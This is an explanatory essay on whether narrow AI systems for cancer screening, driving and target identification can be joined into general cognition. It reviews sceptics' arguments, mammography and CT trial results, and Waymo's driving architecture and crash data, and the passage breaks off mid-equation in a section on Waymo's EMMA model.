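# Whether AI systems for cancer diagnosis, driving and battlefield target identification can be connected into general cognition

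## The claim that separate AI skills do not add up to general cognition

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does several jobs that take people years to learn. Some AI systems detect cancer in medical scans about as accurately as specialist doctors. Others drive passengers through city traffic with nobody at the wheel. Armed forces use others to identify possible targets in drone and satellite images.

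None of these systems can use the knowledge built into another. A doctor driving home who sees another driver slumped and shaking at the wheel might recognise a seizure, guess that the other car will not brake, and leave it room. That judgement draws on both medicine and driving. Software that reads scans has no information about traffic, and ordinary driving software has none about seizures. It is far from obvious that connecting the two would produce the doctor's judgement.

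A common argument generalises from cases like this one to the claim that connecting separate skills, however many engineers build, will not produce general cognition. General cognition is the ability to learn, reason and act across domains, using what one knows in one domain to deal with another. Researchers mostly call a machine with that ability artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss coined the term in 2002 for the title of a book, as Voss and Jovanović recount in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023).

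### How the systems learn

Most of the systems in question are neural networks, which use many layers of simple arithmetic to turn input numbers into an answer. For a scan, the input is the brightness of each point in the image, and the answer might be an estimate of the chance that the scan shows a tumour. In symbols, *y* = *f*(*x*; *w*), where *x* is the input, *y* the output and *w* a list of adjustable numbers called parameters. A network may have from millions to many billions of parameters.

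In the simplest form of training, a computer sets a network's parameters by running it on examples whose right answers people have already supplied, measuring the error in each output, and shifting every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the errors are small and the parameters stay fixed. The examples are the training data, and the finished calculation is a trained model. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, give the example of a spam filter. The input is an email's sender, subject and text, the output is a person's decision to move it to the spam folder, and training produces a gigantic equation relating the two. They add that such an equation goes wrong on data unlike its training data.

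*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes shortcut learning, in which a network learns a statistical association that gives correct answers on the training data for the wrong reasons. This problem can go unnoticed until the network is given data where the association doesn't hold and its accuracy drops.

A neural network represents its input as a large set of intermediate numbers, which it computes before producing an output. Training determines what each number stands for, not the programmers. If engineers train two networks separately, a number that tracks tissue texture in one may therefore be in the same position as a number that tracks the edge of a lane in the other. Much of the case against joining AI systems is based on this mismatch.

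Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, more specific set of data. A hospital supplier might take a network that already sorts everyday photographs and train it further on mammograms. This takes far fewer mammograms than training a network from scratch. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an international panel of scientists reported that improvements in AI increasingly come from refining models after their initial training.

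Engineers build and test a specialist system, often called narrow AI, for a single task or domain. A generalist model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a single trained model that handles many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. The boundary is blurred because a company can fine-tune a generalist model into a specialist system. The everyday use of "AI" for both hides the distinction. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that people apply the term to unrelated technologies, including programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match photographs of faces and generate text, as though they were all one technology. The sentence "AI can read scans and drive cars" is misleading in the same way because it seems to describe one learner with two skills.

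### Where the argument comes from

These doubts predate today's neural networks. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described a "first-step fallacy", the belief that every improvement in a program, however small, moves the field along a continuum that ends in real intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Mitchell retells both remarks and lists the assumed continuum first among four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* quotes the writer Erik Larson as saying that "success with narrow applications gets us not one step closer to general intelligence". Many researchers disagree. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), most of the older community around AGI conferences expected general intelligence to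 differ in kind from narrow AI, while people drawn to the subject by the recent success of neural networks tend to expect step-by-step improvement to produce general intelligence.

Dreyfus and Larson deny that skill in one area is progress towards generality. They leave open what happens when somebody connects many skills, a question two entrepreneurs have addressed.

Charles Simon, the founder of FutureAI, disputes an assumption he attributes to AI developers, that enough narrow applications would eventually grow together into a general intelligence, in *To evolve, AI must face its limitations* (TechTalks, 2022). (The Next Web's 2022 reprint credits Ben Dickson, who published the essay on TechTalks, but the original byline is Simon's.) Simon argues that narrow applications do not store their information in a generalised form, so other applications cannot use it to widen their own range.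 He grants that one might connect a language program to an image program, but argues that the two would not be integrated the way a child integrates hearing and vision.

Simon's essay relies heavily on the example of Sally, an imagined three-year-old stacking blocks. Sally understands that blocks persist when out of sight, that nothing will balance on a round one, and that a tower has to go up before it can come down. Her brain interprets each new thing in the context of everything else she has learned. The example vividly illustrates what integration means, but Simon cites no experiment in which engineers tried to combine narrow systems and failed.

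The other is Peter Voss, one of the three people who coined "AGI" and the chief executive of Aigo.ai. His essay *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI*, published in Towards Data Science, makes two arguments. The first is that narrow systems use so many different architectures, algorithms and data formats that engineers typically could not combine them, let alone get them to support each other. The second is that most narrow systems entirely lack certain abilities: short- and long-term memory that updates as the system runs, learning from a single example, reasoning, and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). Voss holds that these cannot be "bolted on" afterwards, so connecting systems that lack them would not supply them.

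Both rest on Voss's view that the intelligence in a narrow system lies in its designer, who picks the architecture, selects and labels the data, and tunes the settings for one well-defined problem. He also thinks the market rewards this approach, because a dedicated Go program will beat an equally powerful general system at Go. His conclusion is milder than his title. The subtitle reads "Not really. Not likely", and he calls the path from narrow AI to AGI highly unlikely, which is a forecast about engineering rather than a proof.

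### The argument in four premises

Neither Simon nor Voss sets the reasoning out in steps. Put together, it comes to this:

1. Each AI system is competent only in its own domain.
2. General cognition requires understanding that spans domains.
3. Passing results between separate systems does not supply that understanding.
4. One system cannot use what another has learned.

Therefore, connecting such systems cannot yield general cognition.

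The first two premises do not establish the conclusion on their own, because a whole can have a property that none of its parts has. A car company can build a car even though no single department can. The argument therefore needs premises 3 and 4 to rule out the two obvious ways separate systems might become more than a collection. Engineers can let one system use another's outputs, as when a scan reader sends "tumour, 92 per cent" to a program that schedules surgery. Or they can try to transfer parameters or representations from one system to the other. If either method produces understanding that spans domains, the conclusion fails, even if every system is as narrow as Simon and Voss describe.

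Premise 4 looks too strong. Simon asserts it flatly, but Mitchell, who is no enthusiast, in 2021 described transferring learning to new situations as an open problem that an entire subfield was working on. Voss's point about incompatibility supports the weaker claim that systems usually can't share knowledge unless they were designed to.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) dispute premise 3 in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that general capability may first appear in a group of AI agents with complementary skills, none of them general, which they call a "patchwork AGI". (An agent here is an AI program that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code.) In their example of a financial report, one agent coordinates, a second finds market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, a fourth runs the trend analysis, and the coordinator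 writes the summary. The group can do financial analysis although no member can. They compare it to a research institution that solves problems no single polymath could. They also cite Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that very powerful AI was more likely to come from many coordinated services, each with a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. A group meets that definition if it can do the tasks, even if nothing in the group understands the whole report. Simon requires each piece of knowledge to bear on every other, as it does for Sally. Someone who accepts the task-based definition will find premise 2 either false or irrelevant.

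A second difference makes the patchwork a weaker counterexample than it first looks. The agents in the financial example all handle text, and Tomašev and colleagues note that digital agents may be copies of a single base model. Such agents start with a great deal in common. Simon and Voss had in mind systems like a tumour detector and a car's steering software, which share neither a language nor a training history.

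### Two stronger claims

The four-premise argument is an objection to one method of building general cognition, but people often confuse it with the claim that no machine of any design could have general cognition. Simon and Voss cannot believe that broader claim, since both are trying to build such a machine. Simon developed Brain Simulator II, a software platform for AGI research. Voss and Jovanović recommend what they call cognitive AI, designed from the start around continuous learning and concept formation, as the most direct path.

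Landgrebe and Smith make the stronger claim. They argue that a machine with general intelligence would have to master human dialogue, and that no program can do this because dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically. They give three reasons: dialogue breaks the conditions that every known type of model requires, it varies too much for any training set to be large enough, and much of what speakers mean never appears in their words. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith 2025) keeps the core argument that AGI is mathematically impossible. Later developments have weakened the 2019 version of the argument, which reported that nothing close to emulating dialogue existed and gave reasons to think that training on more data would not help. Language models trained on very large bodies of text now converse on an open-ended range of subjects. A defender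 can reply that this still falls short of dialogue "in its full generality", but would then need to restate the standard so that a machine could in principle be seen to fail it. Refuting Landgrebe and Smith would not refute the four premises, because a machine could reach general cognition without being built by joining specialists.

The other claim is that a machine must be conscious, that is, have experiences of its own, before it can have general cognition. Simon adds to the confusion by declaring in his essay that AI "must attain consciousness" to reach the next stage, though the argument about narrow applications does not require consciousness. When a reader objected in the comments, someone who appears to be Simon conceded in an unsigned reply that a general intelligence could be extremely useful without it.

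Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat consciousness, a matter of being, and intelligence, a matter of doing, as independent in principle. A system might solve novel problems with no inner experience, and a simple animal might have vivid experience but little problem-solving ability. They do suspect a link in practice, because some features that several theories associate with consciousness, such as the integration of information and a model of oneself, would also be useful in a general intelligence. *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (2025) argues more firmly that, although experiential awareness is bound up with intelligence in evolved organisms, engineers can build machines that meet all our cognitive requirements without it. On either view, one can ask whether connected systems would have general cognition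 without settling whether they would be conscious.

### An argument from before generalist models

Simon's essay appeared about six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Voss's essay does not mention language models. It describes machine learning as a process in which a person selects and labels the data for one application. This description fits a cancer detector much better than it fits a model that learns by predicting the next word across a huge amount of text. Generalist models existed in 2022, but few people outside the field had used one, and people could still think of "AI" as a set of separate products.

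The argument is about connecting separate systems, but a generalist model is one network that uses a single set of parameters to answer questions about both tumours and traffic. Premise 1 is therefore false of it. The conclusion could be correct about specialists without showing whether general cognition will arrive another way. Generalist models also improve the prospects for connecting specialists. A generalist model can act as the controller, the program that decides which specialist system to call and what to do with the result, and it has some knowledge of both domains. When engineers fine-tune two specialists from the same base model, the specialists also start with the same parameters, which weakens the incompatibility that Voss relied on.

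Simon foresaw part of this. He listed as a second false assumption the idea that a big enough machine-learning system would spontaneously show general intelligence. His evidence was the failure of expert systems, but they are a poor comparison because they ran on rules that human specialists wrote by hand, while a neural network learns from data. He remained unconvinced, and later argued in TechTalks' *Why ChatGPT might slow down AGI* that ChatGPT could delay general intelligence.

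Other sceptics extend the case to generalist models, though for reasons that have little to do with separate skills. Voss and Jovanović object that such models acquire almost all their knowledge before release and do not learn as they go, and that networks can lose old skills when they train on new ones. The first objection still has force. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an extract from a 2026 book, compares today's leading models to a consultant who can be hired only once, reads earlier consultants' notes, does a finite amount of work and is then replaced by a new one.

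In *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance* (Mind Matters, 2025), Larson calls generalist models "Wide AI" and argues that they remain narrow underneath because engineers must still represent the world in a fixed form, as strings of text fragments, and specify a fixed procedure for processing it. Part of his evidence was that progress had stalled with GPT-5, but the models released since have made that evidence out of date.

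In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) calls the range of tasks that large models cover a triumph, but still describes the result as "broader narrow intelligence" because people must choose the prompts and fine-tuning settings and because the model cannot alter its own structure to suit a problem. A large language model given a task better suited to a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions, does not become a decision tree. But general cognition does not seem to require such a change, since a person's brain does not become a different kind of organ for each new problem either.

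## Reading scans for cancer

According to premise 1, each AI system is competent only in its own domain. Breast cancer screening is a good test of this because researchers have studied one commercial system in a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women. The system is Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, and its only function is to find signs of cancer in mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast.

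### From an image to a risk score

A standard screening examination produces four images, two of each breast. Transpara processes them with convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over an image to detect local patterns, such as edges and bright specks, and combine these into larger shapes in later layers. ScreenPoint used more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries to develop the version in the trial. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that more than 10,000 cancers were marked in these images, all confirmed by biopsy. Some of the marks showed tumours that radiologists had overlooked on earlier mammograms, so the network could also learn from their mistakes.

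The network searches each image for suspicious calcium deposits and soft-tissue lumps, and gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 98. The software uses the highest regional score as the score for the whole examination, as Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023) explain in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. It then converts that score to a scale from 1 to 10. ScreenPoint calibrated the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations fall at each point, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*.

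A score of 10 therefore means an examination ranks among the most suspicious, but most women who get one do not have cancer. In an interim analysis of the Swedish trial by Lång and colleagues, about one in 14 women with that score had cancer. Among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, screening found six cancers. Because the software keeps only the highest value, several faint signs in one woman count no more at that step than the most suspicious one.

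The calculation uses only the images, not the woman's medical history or symptoms. But the Swedish programme recalls women who report a lump if radiologists cannot safely call the mammogram normal. Lång and colleagues counted 440 recalls among women with scores of 9 or lower, 114 of them because of self-reported symptoms. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* reports that the closely related version 1.7.1 also leaves earlier mammograms out of the risk score.

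The score also contains no information about the consequences of a recall. A recalled woman faces more imaging, perhaps a biopsy, and some anxious days, while a missed cancer may grow until it is harder to treat. Transpara has no built-in cut-off for recalling a woman, so the people who decide how to use its scores must decide how many unnecessary recalls are worth one extra cancer found.

### A trial of radiologists with AI

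The Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), ran at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, the usual practice in much of Europe. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations that the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious regions, which radiologists could view after a first look without the marks.

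*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. The AI group also needed 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists, 61,248 against 109,692 in the control group, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

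The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round. These tend to be aggressive, so finding more harmless tumours would not reduce them. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 12 per cent fewer per woman screened. The difference was not statistically significant, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents it as a further benefit. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. This met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20 per cent, but it does not establish that AI reduced them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast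 cancer.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups and made the final decision about recall. MASAI is therefore very good evidence for a way of dividing work between radiologists and software, but it cannot show how accurate the software would have been alone. Radiologists also knew the software's scores as they read. Lång and colleagues designed the procedure this way because they hypothesized that a high score would make readers more alert and a low score would make them less likely to raise false alarms.

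The best comparison for the same version of Transpara on its own comes from Denmark. Elhakim and colleagues ran it on 257,671 past mammograms and set the cut-off so that it caught the same share of cancers as the first human reader, 63.7 per cent. At that setting it would have recalled 48 per cent more women. When they instead set the cut-off to match the reader's specificity, its sensitivity fell to 58.6 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the software, since nobody examined the women whom only the AI flagged, and some may have had cancers that surfaced years later. Even so, the results do not appear to show that the software outperforms radiologists.

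The software and the first reader missed different cancers. At the first of those settings, the software flagged 139 of the 562 interval cancers and the first reader flagged 39, but the software missed more of the cancers that human screening had found. When Elhakim and colleagues simulated replacing the first reader with AI, the combined team did about as well as two radiologists. Two readers who make different errors are worth pairing, even if neither understands anything beyond mammograms.

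### A change of equipment

Google's mammography system shows how much a specialist system's competence can depend on conditions that its users barely notice. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested it on 115,973 mammograms from five British National Health Service (NHS) screening services, most of them taken in 2015 and 2016. The system caught 54.1 per cent of cancers and the first human reader 43.7 per cent. Both figures look low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed over 39 months of follow-up, including many that neither a person nor a program had detected at screening. The AI's specificity was slightly lower than the reader's, at 94.3 per cent against 95.2, but the difference was within the margin the researchers had set in advance.

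They then connected the system to 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24. It ran silently, with no effect on anyone's care. After about two weeks, they found that it would have recalled 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers were recalling 3.8 and 5.3 per cent.

This is an example of domain shift, a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it processes in use. The problem was the threshold, the score above which the system recommends recall. The researchers had set it using mammograms from about 2016, and by 2023 several things had changed, including the equipment. Even in the older data, the system had recalled 10.9 per cent of women imaged on a newer model of X-ray machine, against 6.3 per cent for an older model from the same manufacturer. By 2023, human readers were also recalling a smaller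 share of women.

Google's system could still tell cancer from healthy tissue. A common measure of this ability is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen case with the disease above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When the researchers counted only cancers found at screening, the system's AUC was 0.98 in both the old data and the live test. However, the AUC measures only how well a system ranks cases. If every score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but a fixed cutoff for flagging cancer can give the wrong results.

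When Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold, the AI's recall rates at the two services fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent for the human first readers at both. They had aimed for a gap of no more than two percentage points, so the AI still missed the target by a wide margin at the second service. They expect that a new threshold can compensate for moderate shifts, but that bigger changes in imaging may require retraining. A new threshold cannot correct a system that ranks patients badly. Sánchez cites a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose AUC was only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it.

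Google's system scored each examination separately, with fixed parameters and no record of how many it had flagged that week, so people had to compare recall rates to discover that it was flagging too many women. A radiologist who suddenly began recalling three times as many women as a colleague would probably wonder why. Voss's complaint that narrow systems lack memory that updates as they run is accurate for this system.

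The same study suggests that the AI may have been limited by not having a woman's earlier mammograms. At first screenings, when there were no earlier images for anyone to consult, the AI recalled 7.1 per cent of women, compared with 11.8 per cent for the first human reader, and found slightly more cancers. At later screenings, when radiologists could compare new images with old ones, the AI still found the most cancers but also had the highest recall rate. Another difficulty was that the NHS's software required a reason for every recall, which Google's system does not supply.

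### One cancer at a time

Mammography systems are narrow partly because their makers wanted one product for one screening programme. Work at DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, is a better test of whether AI systems that read scans have to stay narrow, because it built several single-cancer models and then a much broader one. All of them read computed tomography (CT) scans, which combine X-rays taken from many angles into a stack of cross-sections through the body.

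*Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes three AI systems for detecting cancer. The first, PANDA (2023), looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without contrast, the injected dye that makes organs stand out. Radiologists can rarely see the disease on such scans. In a check of 20,530 patients' records and scans, PANDA found 31 lesions that doctors had missed. GRAPE, for stomach cancer, followed in 2025 with a study of nearly 100,000 people at 20 hospitals. COCA, for colorectal cancer, followed in 2026 and found five missed cases among 27,433 people. Report's *AI model for detecting esophageal cancer developed in China* (2026) cites DAMO's statement that COCA was more sensitive than radiologists to early colorectal cancer.

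Each model worked very well for one disease but didn't help with others. For every new cancer, the team had to collect cases, have doctors mark the tumours, and train and validate a network, which took two to three years. Zhang Jianpeng, a lead developer of the colorectal model, wondered whether a lifetime would be long enough to cover every cancer at that pace. At two years each, one team building models for 146 conditions in turn would need almost 300 years.

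### RADAR

DAMO developed RADAR, a single vision-language model (one trained on images and text together) that identifies 146 findings in 18 abdominal structures. It appeared in *Science* in September 2026. According to the project page, *RADAR*, the developers trained it on more than 400,000 contrast-enhanced abdominal CT examinations and radiologists' reports on them. Nobody had to mark tumours by hand for this training. The developers did not build RADAR by merging PANDA, GRAPE and COCA.

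Matching each whole scan with its whole report is the obvious way to learn from reports, but it works badly for the abdomen. A report may describe a dozen organs, most of them healthy, and a network that matches it to hundreds of image slices can easily associate "pancreatitis" with an irrelevant region. This is an example of the shortcut learning that Mitchell describes. Shui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a remedy in a smaller forerunner of RADAR, described in *Large-scale and Fine-grained Vision-language Pre-training for Enhanced CT Image Understanding*. Zhang had watched radiologists in hospital and noticed that they check an abdomen organ by organ.

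The forerunner begins with an existing program, TotalSegmentator, which outlines 104 body structures in a scan. The researchers group these into 36 larger ones. A language model splits the report into one piece of text for each organ. If the report does not mention an organ, its text is a sentence stating that it shows no significant abnormality. One network then turns the image of each organ into a list of numbers, called a representation, and another does the same for the text.

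Training makes the two lists for the same organ in the same patient similar. For a given organ, let *v*ᵢ be the image representation for patient *i* and *t*ₖ the text representation for patient *k*. Training adjusts the networks to increase

*p*ᵢ = exp(*v*ᵢ·*t*ᵢ / *τ*) / Σₖ exp(*v*ᵢ·*t*ₖ / *τ*),

where the dot product measures similarity, *τ* controls how sharply differences count, and the sum runs over all the patients in a batch. The value of *p*ᵢ is close to 1 when the image of a patient's liver matches the description of that liver much better than it matches the descriptions of other people's livers. Training also applies the same formula in the other direction, from text to image.

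Training with the formula as written would push the image of one patient's healthy liver away from the description of another's, even though both the images and the descriptions are much the same. Shui and colleagues therefore identify such pairs, along with pairs of patients who have similar diseases, and stop treating them as mismatches.

To check for a disease, RADAR compares an image of the organ with two sentences, one stating that the disease is present and the other that it is absent. The sentence more similar to the image is the answer, and a larger difference in similarity means higher confidence. RADAR also produces a heat map that shows the radiologist which part of the scan the warning concerns.

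RADAR's average AUC over the 146 findings was 0.913 in nearly 40,000 examinations from routine practice and about 0.895 at eight outside hospitals. On 27,267 emergency scans, a setting the team had not specifically trained it for, its average AUC for 17 acute conditions was 0.904. In two groups of patients whose diagnoses pathologists had confirmed, its AUC for cancers of the liver, pancreas, stomach and bowel ranged from 0.891 to 0.984.

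The developers also compared RADAR with 26 radiologists from 14 institutions, who read scans from 300 patients. On average, the model outperformed 23 of them, and the three who did better were all senior, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report. With the model's help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10 per cent and their reading time fell by 31 per cent. However, a test using scans alone favours the model, because doctors ordinarily also use a patient's complaints, history and laboratory tests. According to Qazinform's *Alibaba’s AI detects cancer from CT scans*, DAMO says RADAR is for research only until it has been tested in trials that follow patients forward in time.

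### Where the breadth came from

The breadth came mainly from the reports. A hospital's archive describes whatever radiologists found, so a network can learn about gallstones, cysts and tumours from the same body of text, without a separate project for each. Shui and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this. Their earlier model, trained with scans and reports from 69,086 patients, reached an average AUC of 0.813 on 54 diagnoses. That was 8 percentage points better than a conventional model trained on disease labels and 12.9 points better than one that matched whole scans to whole reports, so the reports helped only once the researchers had found a good way to divide them up.

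This fits Simon's and Voss's expectation that joining narrow systems would not produce breadth, but it is weaker support than it may seem, because there is no sign that DAMO tried to merge its cancer models and failed. Merging them would have been awkward, since PANDA and GRAPE use scans without contrast and RADAR uses scans with it. DAMO also still considers the single-disease models useful for precision and RADAR useful for coverage.

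RADAR's developers also built on existing systems. The published files include organ outlines from TotalSegmentator, itself a specialist system, and a language network called BERT, which other researchers had trained on general text. RADAR therefore used one system's output and reused what another had learned. Neither practice supplied the ability to diagnose, but premises 3 and 4 look less secure when a leading example of a broad medical model depends on both.

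RADAR weakens premise 1 as a claim about what AI systems must be like. The domain grew from one cancer in 2023 to most of the abdomen in 2026 because engineers chose different training data. It is still limited to what a contrast-enhanced CT scan can show. The reports reflect some wider knowledge, because radiologists can consult a patient's history before writing them, but RADAR does not receive that history when it reads a new scan. Merlin, another abdominal CT model, goes somewhat further by also learning from electronic health records.

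A model can also cover many organs without connecting what it finds in them. A doctor who sees a mass in the colon and spots on the liver will suspect a single cancer that has spread. The forerunner's image network processes the whole scan, so a model of this kind could learn such a link from reports that mention it. But the published accuracy figures are averages of separate scores for the 146 findings, so a model could do well on them without relating the liver to the colon.

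## Driving a car

Driving takes several abilities at once, so it tests premise 1 differently from reading scans. A driver has to see what is on the road, guess what other people will do next, choose a path and steer along it. Engineers have tried connecting separate programs for these jobs and training one network to do most of them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has done both and runs the largest American robotaxi service.

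### A chain of separate programs

In the older, modular design, perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects. Prediction software estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, planning software picks a path, and control software converts the path into steering and braking. Different teams can build and test the parts. When a car brakes for no reason, engineers can check each part's output to find the fault.

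Driving systems built from separate parts are weakest where the parts connect. Perception software might describe a pedestrian with a label and seven numbers: three for position, three for size and one for heading. The rest of the image isn't passed on, so a pedestrian looking at a phone and one watching the approaching car can have identical descriptions. Engineers can add a field for where a person is looking, but they have to anticipate the need for it. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *EMMA* that interfaces designed by experts for particular situations may work poorly in new ones.

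Errors also pass down the chain. If perception software labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, prediction software will forecast walking speed, and the planner may steer the car out in front of the bicycle. A planner that receives only the list of objects cannot recheck the image. If four parts were each right 99 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the whole chain would be right only about 96 per cent of the time (0.99⁴).

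An end-to-end system is a single network that takes in sensor data and produces a path. Training compares that path with the one a human driver took and adjusts all the parameters, including those that process the images. If a pedestrian's gaze helps to predict the driver's path, the network can learn to represent it without anyone adding a field for it.

Engineers may be unable to tell why an end-to-end driving network chose a path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects purely end-to-end driving for this reason. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate and that nobody can press "refresh" on a moving car. The difficulty is real, although Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because some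 of its competitors rely on end-to-end systems.

### Waymo's compromise

Waymo's current design is somewhere between the two. The company says the industry once used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and notice when a light turned green, and that this "modular spaghetti" became unmaintainable at scale. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the replacement, a large model with three main parts.

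In Waymo's driving system, a sensor fusion encoder supports fast reactions by combining data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A vision-language model handles rare scenes that take more interpretation. Waymo trained it using Google's generalist model Gemini and then fine-tuned it on driving data. A world decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path.

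The parts of Waymo's driving system exchange learned representations as well as lists of objects, so less detail is lost between them. Training can adjust the parameters of every part to reduce errors in the final output. Waymo keeps the lists because other software can check them. A separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

Waymo uses a burning vehicle to illustrate what the vision-language model adds. The lane beside it may be clear, so software that checks only for free space might drive past. The vision-language model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. This resembles the doctor who recognises a seizure at the wheel, since knowledge from outside driving changes how the car drives. Gemini's knowledge also covers medicine, but Waymo's published examples are a fire and a police officer's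 hand signals, not a medical emergency.

Waymo reports that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to drive alone. The full system is also too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller networks to imitate it, a process called distillation. It is unclear how much of Gemini's general knowledge the smaller networks retain.

### The crash record

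Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 estimated for human drivers. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95 per cent less frequent than estimated for human drivers. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance.

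| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo researchers. In the latest, from 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analysed 56.7 million miles of driving and found much the same pattern, including 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to Waymo.

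The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have told the police about. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, though the sample there was small.

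Rear-end collisions may have fallen less than other types because a driving system has limited control over the car behind it. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40 per cent less often, Smart Cities Dive reports.

Both comparisons favour Waymo in some ways. During the IIHS study period, Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and they often travelled empty, so fewer people could be hurt, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes. Waymo's own human baseline excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, but it does not adjust for time of day and relies on an estimate that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported.

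The baseline also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is the right one for asking whether Waymo's cars make the roads safer, but a careful driver would be harder to beat. Waymo sometimes uses that stricter standard. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

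These limits don't make it likely that Waymo's cars are worse than average drivers on the streets where they operate. At least on those streets, the cars combine several abilities to drive very competently.

### EMMA

Waymo's crash record cannot show how much joint training contributed, because the company changed many other things over the same years. EMMA, a research model that Hwang and colleagues at Waymo built on a small version of Gemini, provides more direct evidence.

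EMMA turns driving into questions about images. Its input is video from cameras around the car, plus text giving an instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions. Its output is also text. The planning task can be written as

*O* = *G*(*T*₁, *T*₂, *V*),

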